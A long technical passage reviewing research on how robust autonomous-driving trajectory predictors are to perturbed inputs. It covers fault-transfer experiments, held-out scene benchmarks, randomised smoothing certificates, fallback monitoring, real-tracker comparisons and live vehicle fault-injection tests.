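Real errors would be smaller on average, but the pattern would still be easy to recognise. A network that had learned only two orientations would have low errors at 0 and 90 degrees, a peak around 45 degrees, and a high error at −90 degrees, the mirror image of the trained fault. The result at 10 degrees would matter most in practice, because small heading errors are presumably much more common than large ones.

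Training for the other two faults has the same weakness. The networks trained with either a complete map or none, and with either a full history or a single observation, so training left out intermediate cases such as half a map or a track of four observations. Drawing the severity at random during training, as Salehi and colleagues did, would be an easy improvement.

### The missing experiment

Besides the 14 missing scores, a full experiment should include a network trained on all the faults, a test fault that no network trained on, and a combination of faults. The control network should train on two copies of the clean data so that it gets as many updates as the others. The minADE values below (in metres) are invented and only show how to read such a table.

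| Trained on clean data and | Clean | No map | One observation | Wrong heading | Swapped identities | No map and one observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A second clean copy | 1.4 | 2.9 | 4.0 | 18.0 | 3.0 | 6.5 |
| No map | 1.4 | 1.6 | 4.9 | 17.0 | 3.4 | 6.0 |
| One observation | 1.4 | 3.3 | 1.8 | 18.5 | 1.9 | 4.1 |
| Wrong heading | 1.5 | 2.9 | 4.2 | 1.5 | 3.1 | 6.6 |
| All three, one at a time | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 |
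| The tested fault itself | – | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 2.8 |

The useful comparison is down each column. The top row gives the error without any protection, and the bottom row gives the error of a network trained specifically for that test. The share of the possible improvement that another network achieves is

share transferred = (top row − network's error) / (top row − bottom row)

In this invented example, training on single observations helps with swapped identities, with a share of (3.0 − 1.9)/(3.0 − 1.6) ≈ 79%. That would make sense if the network had learned to rely less on older positions, which a swap corrupts. Training without maps makes the result on single observations worse, with a share of (4.0 − 4.9)/(4.0 − 1.8) ≈ −41%. This could happen if the network had learned to depend more on the history.

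The last column tests two faults occurring together. The network trained on all three faults had these two only separately in its training data. It achieves 78% of the possible improvement, but its error of 3.6 m is still 2.4 times its error on clean data. Such combinations may be normal when a cyclist comes out from behind a van.

Shares near zero in most of the untrained cells would support the 2023 argument. Large positive shares would suggest that training on a varied set of faults also protects against other faults, but wouldn't guarantee it.

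A tester can also leave out each known fault in turn, train on all the others, and test on the one left out. This only roughly imitates an unforeseen fault, because the tester knew about the omitted fault and may have designed the training with it in mind. The test would be more convincing if another team chose the faults after training, ideally from vehicle logs.

### Evidence from image classifiers

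Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) ran this kind of experiment on image classifiers in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*. The networks sorted photographs into 16 categories, such as dogs, cars and chairs. Each network was trained on one type of distortion and then tested on the others.

Geirhos and colleagues found that each network outperformed human observers on the distortion it was trained on. On other distortions, the training helped slightly in a few cases and did harm in others. Salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white, while uniform noise changes every pixel by a random amount. The two look similar to people, but a network trained on either one was close to guessing on the other.

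Geirhos and colleagues also trained networks on eight image conditions at once and left out one of the two kinds of noise. Accuracy on the left-out noise was 11 to 14%, compared with about 6% for guessing and more than 70% for a network trained on that noise. Training on the other conditions therefore gave at most (14 − 6)/(70 − 6) ≈ 12% of the improvement over guessing that training on the noise itself gave. They draw much the same conclusion as the 2023 benchmark, that nobody can train on every possible distortion, but they had tested how little training on some distortions helps with others.

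Transfer can be much better when the training and test distortions have similar effects. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, trained classifiers on altered images and tested them on motion blur, which none of the training images contained. Geometric changes, such as shifting the image, helped a lot, while colour changes didn't help. Their method overlaid several altered copies of each image, and overlaying shifted copies looks like blur.

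Similarity was measured by how each alteration changed the output of a network's last hidden layer, averaged over many images. The measure was the distance between the average effect of the test corruption and the closest example among the training alterations. Across 512 combinations of training alterations, error tended to be lower when this distance was smaller. The rank correlation was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions.

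Mintun and colleagues then built a test set from corruptions that were, by this measure, far from the usual ones. Training methods designed for robustness did significantly worse on it, although some still did better than ordinary training. A good score on a standard set of corruptions can therefore partly reflect how similar those corruptions are to the training data.

They also found that only a small share of the training examples needs to resemble the test corruption. In one test with noisy images, the error stayed low until almost none of the training images contained that noise. If the same is true of trajectory predictors, a developer could include many different faults in the training data instead of perturbing half of it for one fault, as was done in 2023.

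These classifiers are old and small by current standards, so the exact numbers may no longer hold. The general approach is still in use, and *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) describes data augmentation as a dominant way to make classifiers robust. It also reports that features that stay reliable under noise or fog become scarcer in the deeper layers of a network.

Image classification is most comparable to trajectory prediction for random errors in positions, which resemble noise in pixels. The comparison is weaker for missing inputs, because an image classifier receives only a photograph, whereas a trajectory predictor receives a history, a map and data on other road users, which partly duplicate one another. A network trained with one of these inputs missing might therefore predict better when another is missing, so robustness could transfer to new perturbations better than it did for images.

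A tester could record how each fault changes a predictor's hidden layers, then use the similarity measure to check whether training on one fault protects against others with similar effects. The tester would need to average these changes carefully, because left and right heading errors might cancel out.

### Types of scene held back from training

A predictor can also receive accurate data about a kind of traffic that its training barely covered. In ControlledShifts, Navarro and colleagues test this by deliberately splitting about 45,000 Waymo scenes unevenly. One function describes each scene, for example by scoring how dangerous it is, and a second uses that description to choose which scenes to hold back for testing.

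Unlike the benchmark that deletes background road users, two others leave the scenes unaltered and hold some of them back from training. EgoSafeShift holds back the 15% of scenes most safety-relevant for the recording car, such as those where several road users cross its path. The Environments benchmark converts each road map into a graph, groups similar graphs and holds back the most distinctive groups, which turned out to be mainly long, straight roads with few crossings.

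The table shows the change from familiar to held-out scenes. The collision rate is the share of scenes where a predicted path comes within 0.25 m of another road user's true path.

| Model | EgoSafeShift, minADE | EgoSafeShift, collision rate | Environments, minADE | Environments, collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model without map or traffic | +8% | +8% | +0.4% | −7% |
| AutoBot | +23% | +45% | +18% | −2% |
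| Scene Transformer | +14% | +21% | +26% | −9% |
| Wayformer | +9% | +27% | +10% | −0.1% |
| MTR | +13% | +28% | +10% | −8% |

When Navarro and colleagues split the scenes at random instead, minADE changed by less than 1% on average. The uneven split therefore explains most of these differences, although they trained each model only once per benchmark.

In the safety-relevant scenes, the four larger models' collision rates rose proportionally more than their minADE, so a tester who looked only at minADE would underestimate the problem.

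The results on straight roads are more surprising, since such roads should be easy. The simple model's minADE hardly changed, so the recording car's motion was apparently no harder to predict from its past. The other four models probably lost accuracy because the map or the traffic was unfamiliar. Wayformer's minADE was still far lower than the simple model's, at 1.15 m against 2.71 m. AutoBot's was slightly higher, at 2.78 m, although its end-point error was less than half the simple model's.

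Navarro and colleagues summarise the results in two scores. For each metric, they calculate

score = √( reference error on familiar scenes / model's error on familiar scenes × reference error on held-back scenes / model's error on held-back scenes )

and then average over five metrics. For quality, the reference is the simple model. For stability, it is the same model trained and tested on the random split. A score above 1 is better than the reference. Using minADE alone, Wayformer's quality on Environments is √(2.699/1.040 × 2.709/1.145) ≈ 2.48, and its stability is √(0.880/1.040 × 0.887/1.145) ≈ 0.81.

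On average across all five metrics and three benchmarks, Wayformer has the highest quality (2.80) but a stability of only 0.95. The simple model has the highest stability (1.03), largely because its accuracy is low even without perturbations and has little room to fall.

Stability is also hard to interpret because it compares errors on different scenes. The simple model scores 1.19 on Environments, probably because the scenes in that split suited it better, not because unfamiliar roads made it more accurate. The formula gives equal weight to familiar and held-back scenes, so a model with twice the reference error on held-back scenes and half the reference error on familiar ones would score 1. The raw errors on held-back scenes are therefore more useful to a developer.

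ControlledShifts doesn't test missing maps or wrong headings, but its method could be applied to real gaps in tracks. The Waymo data marks missing states, so a tester could hold out the 15% of scenes with the most gaps for testing and train on the rest. Unlike simulated faults, these gaps would have natural lengths and positions.

### What a certificate covers

All these experiments test a limited number of inputs. Certification aims for a guarantee that covers every input change below a certain size. A common method is randomised smoothing, which runs the predictor on many copies of the input, each with different random noise, and combines the results. This reduces the influence of a small input change on the combined prediction.

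Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, tested the method without calculating a guarantee. They used an algorithm to find harmful changes to a target's history, of up to 1 m in the strongest attack. On recordings of German roundabouts, this attack raised the error of Trajectron++ from 0.12 m to 6.3 m. Averaging predictions from 20 noisy copies reduced the error to 2.7 m.

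However, with the same setting, smoothing raised Trajectron++'s error on unaltered roundabout data from 0.12 to 0.34 m. In most other tests, Schumann and colleagues found a setting that kept the error on unaltered data close to its original value. They leave open whether guaranteed bounds would be tight enough to be useful.

*Certified Human Trajectory Prediction* (2024) calculates a range within which the smoothed output stays if the input changes by less than a set radius. Adding more noise narrows this range but makes the predictions less accurate.

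Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *TrajRS*, calculate how far past positions can change before the prediction may become unacceptable. They start from a recorded scene with a known future and choose an acceptable average error, such as 2 m. They then add random noise to all past positions 10,000 times and count how often the best of 20 predictions is acceptable. From this count they calculate a cautious lower estimate p of the probability of an acceptable prediction. If p is above 50%, the certified radius is

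R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where σ is the standard deviation of the added noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. For σ = 0.4 m and p = 97.7%, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2 and the radius is 0.8 m.

The radius limits the combined change, which is the square root of the sum of all squared shifts. A radius of 0.8 m allows a shift of 0.8 m in one position, or 0.28 m in each of the target's eight positions. Changes to neighbours' tracks count towards the same limit. The theorem guarantees that at least half of the noisy copies would still give an acceptable prediction if the combined change stays within the radius.

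This guarantee holds for any pattern of small errors, including patterns that nobody has thought of. It doesn't cover the larger faults that a car may encounter:

- **V2X noise.** With σ = 2 m in each coordinate, the combined change to eight positions is typically about 8 m. The largest radius that TrajRS could certify in its main pedestrian tests, with σ = 1 m, is about 3.2 m.
- **Late detection.** Suppose software fills the seven missing positions of a walking pedestrian with the latest one. At 1.4 m/s and 0.4 s between positions, the combined change is 0.56 · √(1² + 2² + … + 7²) ≈ 6.6 m.
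- **A missing map.** TrajRS doesn't use a map at all. In a predictor that does, overwriting 100 lane points that are each 30 m from the target with zeros would be a combined change of 300 m.

Much more noise could increase the radius, but it would eventually make the predictions too poor to certify. If the software deletes the map instead of overwriting it, the input has a different number of values, so its distance from the original input is undefined and can't be compared with the radius.

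The certificate also requires the true future path, so a car can't calculate it while driving. The accepted error of 2 m is about seven to ten times the original models' average errors on the same data. Certification therefore seems most useful for checking sensitivity to small position errors, including deliberate ones.

### Monitoring and a fallback instead of a guarantee

A developer can accept the 2023 argument and still reply that a car can stay safe without a predictor that is robust to everything. The developer can limit the car to certain streets and weather conditions, which makes some faults much less likely. Software can also monitor the predictor's input and switch to a simpler method when it detects a fault.

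The constant-velocity model is an obvious candidate to replace MotionCNN when headings are wrong, because its error in the 2023 benchmark is then less than half of MotionCNN's. MotionCNN is still much more accurate under the other two faults, so switching to the constant-velocity model for every fault would often make predictions worse.

Even for wrong headings, the monitor has to be reasonably reliable. A false alarm replaces an error of 1.39 m with one of 8.83 m, which costs 7.44 m. A correct alarm saves 18.74 − 8.83 = 9.91 m. Switching lowers the average error if more than

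7.44 / (7.44 + 9.91) ≈ 43%

of alarms are correct. This figure only applies to errors of 90 degrees. For a heading error of 10 degrees, the original network may well be the better choice.

Monitoring may make the problem of unforeseen faults easier, because a monitor only has to detect that something is unusual, not predict the cyclist's path. It doesn't remove the problem, since someone still has to decide what the monitor looks for. Navarro and colleagues cite work on uncertainty estimates, groups of models, and methods that use a network's gradients to detect unfamiliar scenes. Strong disagreement within a group of models can be a warning sign, although models trained on the same data may all make the same mistake.

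The cross-perturbation experiment could also test whether the monitor detects faults that were absent from training. For each such fault, the tester would record the size of the prediction error and how often the monitor raised an alarm. The most dangerous faults would be those that caused large errors without an alarm.

The fallback can also fail together with the main predictor. If the tracker gets a cyclist's velocity wrong, for instance, both predictions may be wrong, and slowing down may be better than switching to another predictor.

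## Comparing simulated perturbations with real perception and driving

A tester can check simulated faults against the errors of a car's own detector and tracker. Less accurate predictions may also make the car drive worse, depending on its planner.

### Checking a simulated fault against real ones

This check needs sensor recordings of scenes with careful offline labels. The tester runs the vehicle's own detector and tracker on the recordings as they would run on the road, without access to later frames. This gives two versions of most tracks, one from the vehicle's software and one from the labels. After pairing them, the tester can measure the position and heading errors, how long each gap lasts and how often identities change.

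The next step is to compare these errors with the simulated ones, starting with their size and duration. A large heading error, for example, may last one frame or two seconds. How often faults occur together also matters. Suppose 4% of targets have only one observation and 2% have a heading error above 45 degrees. If the two faults were unrelated, 0.08% of targets would have both. If 1.5% of targets in the recordings have both, most of the large heading errors belong to road users the car has only just detected, and a test that applies the two faults separately would miss that combination.

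Finally, the tester runs the predictor on the same targets with clean tracks, perturbed tracks and the car's own tracks. Suppose minADE for newly detected road users is 1.4 m with clean tracks, 2.5 m with simulated late detections and 3.1 m with the car's own tracks. The simulation then reproduces (2.5 − 1.4)/(3.1 − 1.4) ≈ 65% of the real increase in error. The rest might come from something the simulation left out, such as errors in estimated speed.

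Road users that the detector misses completely must be handled separately, because there is no prediction to score. A system that detects only the 60 easiest of 100 cyclists could get a better minADE than one that detects 90. *Forecasting from LiDAR via Future Object Detection* (Peri, Luiten and colleagues, 2022) showed that simple baselines can exploit the standard forecasting metrics when detection is part of the task, and proposed metrics that score detection and forecasting together. A simpler option is to compute minADE only for targets that every system detected and report the share of missed targets next to it.

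### Simulated identity switches and a real tracker

Trabelsi, Beveridge and Blanchard (2021) carried out part of this comparison in *Motion Prediction Performance Analysis for Autonomous Driving Systems*. They trained three predictors on the Lyft Prediction Dataset, which contains 1,118 hours of driving in Palo Alto, to predict the next five seconds from one second of history. The first predictor received images of all road users' past positions that didn't show which positions belonged to the same road user. The second received images that included this information. The third, a hybrid model, processed each road user's track with an LSTM.

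They then replaced the dataset's identities with those from a tracker that had won a nuScenes competition.

| Predictor | Average error, dataset's identities | Average error, real tracker |
|---|---|---|
| Without identities | 1.379 m | 1.379 m |
| Identities in the image | 1.328 m | 1.478 m |
| Hybrid | 1.345 m | 1.485 m |

Identities reduced the error by only 2 to 4% with perfect tracking. With the real tracker, the predictor that didn't use them was the most accurate, which supports the approach HiMAP later took.

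In a separate test, Trabelsi and colleagues simulated identity switches. With a 1% chance of a one-frame switch, the hybrid's error was also 1.485 m. The exact match is presumably a coincidence, and it doesn't show that the simulated switches resembled the tracker's. At the same 1% chance, two-frame switches raised the error by 35.5%, so rarer but longer switches could have produced the same average error. Trabelsi and colleagues don't report how often the real tracker switched identities or how long the switches lasted.

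The meaning of the 1% is also uncertain. They describe it as a chance per track, but if only one track in a hundred were affected, its error would have to grow by 14 m to raise the average by 0.14 m. That seems far too much for one wrong frame, so the chance may have applied to each frame separately.

### Pedestrians seen from a moving robot

*EgoTraj-Bench* includes position errors and missed detections as well as identity switches. Its noisy tracks come from running an ordinary detector (YOLOv8) and tracker (BoT-SORT) on video from a robot moving among pedestrians indoors. Overhead cameras recorded the same people and provided the reference tracks. The benchmark contains 36,947 pairs, each with 3.2 seconds of noisy history and a clean track covering the same period and the next 4.8 seconds.

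The paper compares this data with T2FPV, an earlier dataset that simulates a pedestrian's view by rendering artificial video from recorded tracks.

| Data | Share of invalid observations | Average position error in the history |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated video, five scenes | 28–51% | 1.23–5.66 m |
| Real robot video | 37% | 0.66 m |

The simulation had about the right share of missing observations, but its position errors were roughly two to nine times as large as the real ones. The paper suggests that better reference tracks and more careful processing may explain part of the difference. The processing also removed some of the worst cases. It treated an observation as invalid if the person covered 100 pixels or fewer, or seemed to move at 2 m/s or more. It also dropped every history with fewer than three valid observations, which excluded pedestrians who had only just appeared.

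On the simulated video, the best-of-20 error of existing predictors rose from about 0.20 m with clean histories to 0.67 m. The simulated position errors were larger than the real ones, so this increase may overstate the loss of accuracy on a real robot.

Pairing a moving observer's tracks with an independent reference would also work for cars, as would checking whether simulated errors are too large. The numbers don't transfer, because a car usually has lidar, which measures distance much better than a single camera, and it has to predict much faster road users. The speed limit of 2 m/s alone would remove nearly every moving cyclist.

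### Passing the tracker's uncertainty to the predictor

Whatever the size of the errors, a predictor could use an estimate of which positions are doubtful. Da Silva Martins et al. calculate one from the tracker's output. When a tracker extends a track, it often has several detections to choose from. Their method gives each one a weight according to how well it fits the track, with the weights adding up to 1. The estimated position is the weighted average, and its variance follows from the law of total variance:

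total variance = weighted average of the detections' own variances + weighted average of their squared distances from the estimated position

A detection's own variance is the squared size of its box divided by the detector's confidence. It is therefore higher for large or low-confidence boxes, but it isn't a calibrated estimate.

Suppose our cyclist is passing another one, and the tracker has two detections 2 m apart, each with a standard deviation of 0.5 m (a variance of 0.25 m²). If the detections have weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the estimated position is 0.2 m from the first and 1.8 m from the second. The total variance along the line between them is 0.25 + 0.9 · 0.2² + 0.1 · 1.8² = 0.61 m², a standard deviation of 0.78 m. With equal weights, the estimated position is halfway between the two cyclists, where nobody is riding, but the standard deviation rises to 1.12 m, which indicates that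 the estimate is less certain.

The predictor receives five numbers for each past position instead of two: the coordinates, their standard deviations and the correlation between them. For each future position, it also outputs a standard deviation for each coordinate and the correlation between the two coordinates. Only the input and output layers have to change. If a supplier's tracker doesn't expose its internal weights, a developer can estimate them from how much each new box overlaps the last one in the track.

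For training, Da Silva Martins et al. add drifting errors to clean tracks, with sizes drawn from a real tracker's measured errors. In the full method, a second network, the teacher, receives the clean tracks, and the first network learns to match its predictions. They test three pedestrian predictors on real tracker output from Oxford Town Centre, a surveillance video. The table gives minADE for the best of 20 candidates.

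| Training data | VISTA | MART | SingularTrajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean tracks | 1.57 m | 0.81 m | 0.91 m |
| Clean tracks, with a Kalman filter in the test | 0.69 m | 0.76 m | 0.76 m |
| Real tracker output | 0.91 m | 0.68 m | 0.72 m |
| Simulated errors | 0.64 m | 0.58 m | 0.60 m |
| Simulated errors and a teacher | 0.56 m | 0.51 m | 0.54 m |

Training on simulated errors worked better than training on the output of the same tracker that produced the test data. This is encouraging for perturbation-based training, at least when the size of the simulated errors comes from measurements. One possible reason is that a simulation can produce many different errors for the same track, while the tracker produces only one version.

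Prediction error also depended on how the input errors varied over time. It was 0.02 m higher for MART, 0.10 m higher for SingularTrajectory and 0.28 m higher for VISTA when the input errors were independent than when they drifted.

All the predictors in the table received the uncertainty, but passing it on helped less than training on noisy tracks. After training on simulated errors, VISTA had an error of 0.72 m without any uncertainty in its input or output, only 0.08 m higher than with uncertainty in both.

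The training also made VISTA's uncertainty estimates more reliable. When VISTA was trained on clean tracks, the regions that should have contained the true position 95% of the time did so only 26% of the time. The full method raised this to 86% but increased the average area of the regions from 0.8 to 8 m².

These results come from pedestrians filmed by fixed cameras, with training and test data from different parts of the same video. The method also doesn't handle missing observations or completed identity switches, so it wouldn't solve late detections.

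### Large harmless errors and small dangerous ones

Even if a simulation reproduced the loss of prediction accuracy exactly, the tester still wouldn't know how that loss affects the driving. Suppose an oncoming car has just passed the automated car. The predictor predicts that the other car will continue at 15 m/s, but it drives at 10 m/s. The average error over eight seconds is 5 m/s · 4.05 s ≈ 20 m, but this doesn't affect the automated car's driving because the other car is already behind it.

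Suppose the predictor expects the cyclist to ride parallel to the automated car's path, one metre to the right of it. She swerves 1.5 m to the left around a pothole for one second and otherwise rides exactly as predicted. The average prediction error over eight seconds is only 1.5/8 ≈ 0.19 m, but during that one second she is in the car's way.

minADE also ignores false alarms. If one candidate matches the cyclist's true path exactly but a more probable one has her crossing the road, minADE is zero even though the car may brake hard for no reason.

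A closed-loop test can measure such effects, because the planner acts on the predictions and the car's new position affects what happens next. In *Measuring What Matters*, Da, Isele and colleagues (2026) ran closed-loop tests in 9,059 nuScenes scenarios with three learned predictors and a single planner. They scored the driving by collisions, jerky movement and travel time, then calculated how strongly this score correlated with prediction accuracy.

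| Predictor | Accuracy and overall driving score | Accuracy and efficiency | Accuracy and collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTR | −0.34 | −0.29 | 0.12 |
| AutoBot | −0.37 | −0.31 | 0.02 |
| Wayformer | −0.40 | −0.31 | 0.05 |

A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect match, and 0 would mean no linear relationship. Accuracy here is the average displacement error with its sign reversed, so the negative correlations in the first column mean the car tended to drive worse where the predictions were better.

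Each correlation appears to compare different scenarios for the same predictor, so it doesn't mean that a developer should choose a less accurate predictor. In a traffic jam, for example, the other cars hardly move and are easy to predict, but the automated car makes slow progress, which fits the negative correlation with efficiency. The very weak correlation with collisions is more worrying, because it suggests that displacement error is a poor indicator of which scenarios are dangerous.

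Da and colleagues propose a score that rewards widely spread candidate trajectories in critical scenarios and accuracy in simple ones. It correlated positively with the driving score for all three predictors, but only at 0.18 to 0.27. Spread alone correlated with the driving score at about −0.6 for two predictors and +0.6 for the third, so the new score may not work equally well for other models.

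They didn't perturb the predictors' input. A useful extension would run each scenario three times (with clean input, with a fault, and with the same fault after retraining) and count the collisions. Comparing runs of the same scenario would keep differences in traffic difficulty from distorting the result.

### Injecting faults into a moving car

In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) tested faults in a real Volkswagen Passat driving at 20 km/h on a public street with curves and parked cars. They tested two driving systems, a neural network that steers directly from camera images and a system that detects obstacles with lidar and plans a path around them. They didn't measure trajectory prediction, but their results show how well offline scores predict what happens on the road.

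They first applied 72 faults, such as noise, blur, fog and missing lidar points, to a 128-second recording, then checked whether the car's computers could apply each fault quickly enough for live driving. Some snow simulations took 22 to 36 seconds per lidar scan, while a simplified version took 1.6 milliseconds. Speed would hardly be a problem for the 2023 perturbations, since simulating a wrong heading takes only one addition.

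For the live test, Lambertenghi and colleagues started each remaining fault at its highest severity and lowered the severity if the car failed. For the camera system, the rank correlation between offline steering error and the live failure rate was 0.56, where 1 would mean the same order in both tests. For the lidar system, the correlation between lost detections and failures was 0.40. The offline results were therefore somewhat informative, but they didn't identify the worst faults. The camera system's five worst combinations of fault and severity offline included none of its five worst in the live test, and for the lidar system the two lists shared only two combinations.

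Randomly thinning the lidar points removed about 26% of the detections offline, averaged over severities, yet the car completed the route at the highest severity. Adding uniform noise to the points removed only about 6%, but one run ended in a collision after a tenth of the route. Lambertenghi and colleagues noticed that parked cars briefly disappeared and reappeared during the live runs, which probably prevented the planner from settling on a path. A similar problem froze the simulated car in *ADPerf*. An average detection rate doesn't measure whether the missed detections are spread out or happen at the worst moment.

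In the camera system, feedback can make small errors grow. If the car steers slightly too far left, the next image shows the road from a position that may be rare in the training data, so the next steering error may be larger. A recording can't show this because the car in it always returns to the correct path.

They appear to have run each combination of fault and severity only once, so chance may account for some of the differences between the rankings. Failures also clustered at particular places on the route, so another street might have produced a different ranking.

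Lambertenghi and colleagues also retrained the camera network on the original images plus a copy of each, perturbed with a random fault at a random severity. The original and retrained networks then drove the route three times in each of five real conditions.

| Condition | Original network, completed runs | Retrained network, completed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Wet road | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
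| Mud on the windscreen | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Low sun | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Raindrops | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

This is good evidence that training on simple artificial faults can help with real ones. Some of the test conditions, such as sun glare and raindrops, had close equivalents in training. The listed faults don't include a wet road surface, so the wet-road result suggests some protection against unforeseen conditions. However, the network was trained and tested on the same street. As in the 2023 benchmark, there was no control network trained for longer on clean data alone.

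Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues left vehicle tests of their retrained predictors to future work, and it is unclear whether anyone has since published one. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025), a survey, still described a benchmark of motion prediction under realistic conditions as clearly needed. A first test could avoid putting anyone at risk by running the original and retrained predictors side by side on a car's live tracks while a person drives. Offline labelling could supply the true paths afterwards. This would show whether retraining improves prediction accuracy on real tracks, but not whether it makes the car drive better.

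### When there is no object list

The 2023 perturbations require tracks and a map that the tester can change before they reach the predictor. Some newer driving models have no such interface, because a single network turns camera images into the car's own path. A tester has to alter the images for these models, since there is no way to directly delete the cyclist's history or rotate her heading.

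In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) tested Alpamayo R1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on 1,996 recorded scenarios, adding noise or fog to the camera images or changing their brightness. The model uses images from several cameras and the car's past motion to produce a path of 64 points over 6.4 seconds and a short written explanation, for example that the car should keep its distance from the vehicle ahead.

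The score also means something different in such a test. It measures how far the model's path is from the one the car drove, although another path might have been just as safe. A worse score doesn't show whether the model missed the cyclist, misjudged her speed or planned badly.

The average error rose only from 2.00 m on clean images to 2.09 m in heavy fog and 2.30 m with the strongest noise, compared with 6.32 m for a constant-velocity path. But the perturbations often changed the paths considerably without moving them further from the recorded one on average, much as predictions changed when Roelofs and colleagues deleted irrelevant road users.

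Priyadershi and Frtunikj measured this change separately. With the strongest noise, it exceeded 5 m in 71% of scenarios, which they describe as enough to cross several lanes at motorway speed. Their formula doesn't support this reading, because it combines the distances at all 64 points:

deviation = √(d₁² + d₂² + … + d₆₄²)

If two paths are the same distance d apart at every point, the deviation is √64 · d = 8d. A deviation of 5 m therefore corresponds to a typical distance of about 0.6 m.

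The explanations partly make up for the missing object list. In one example, the explanation changed from keeping distance from the vehicle ahead to there being no road user that needed attention. The average deviation was 21.8 m (about 2.7 m per point) when the explanation changed, compared with 4.1 m (about 0.5 m per point) when it stayed the same. This is only a correlation, and under strong noise the explanations often remained fluent while the path changed.

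Even the mildest noise changed the explanation in 18% of scenarios. The model generates its words partly at random, so a tiny change in the image could lead to a different word even though Priyadershi and Frtunikj fixed the random seed. Running the clean images with several seeds would show how often the explanation changes without any fault.

A changed explanation could serve as a warning, but the test detected the change by comparing the model's output with its output for a clean image, which a car in fog doesn't have. To roughly reproduce the late-detection test, a tester could paint the van over the cyclist in all but the newest camera frames. Testing the effect on driving would require a simulator that pauses during each prediction, because predictions took 8 to 15 seconds each on an Nvidia A100 graphics processor.
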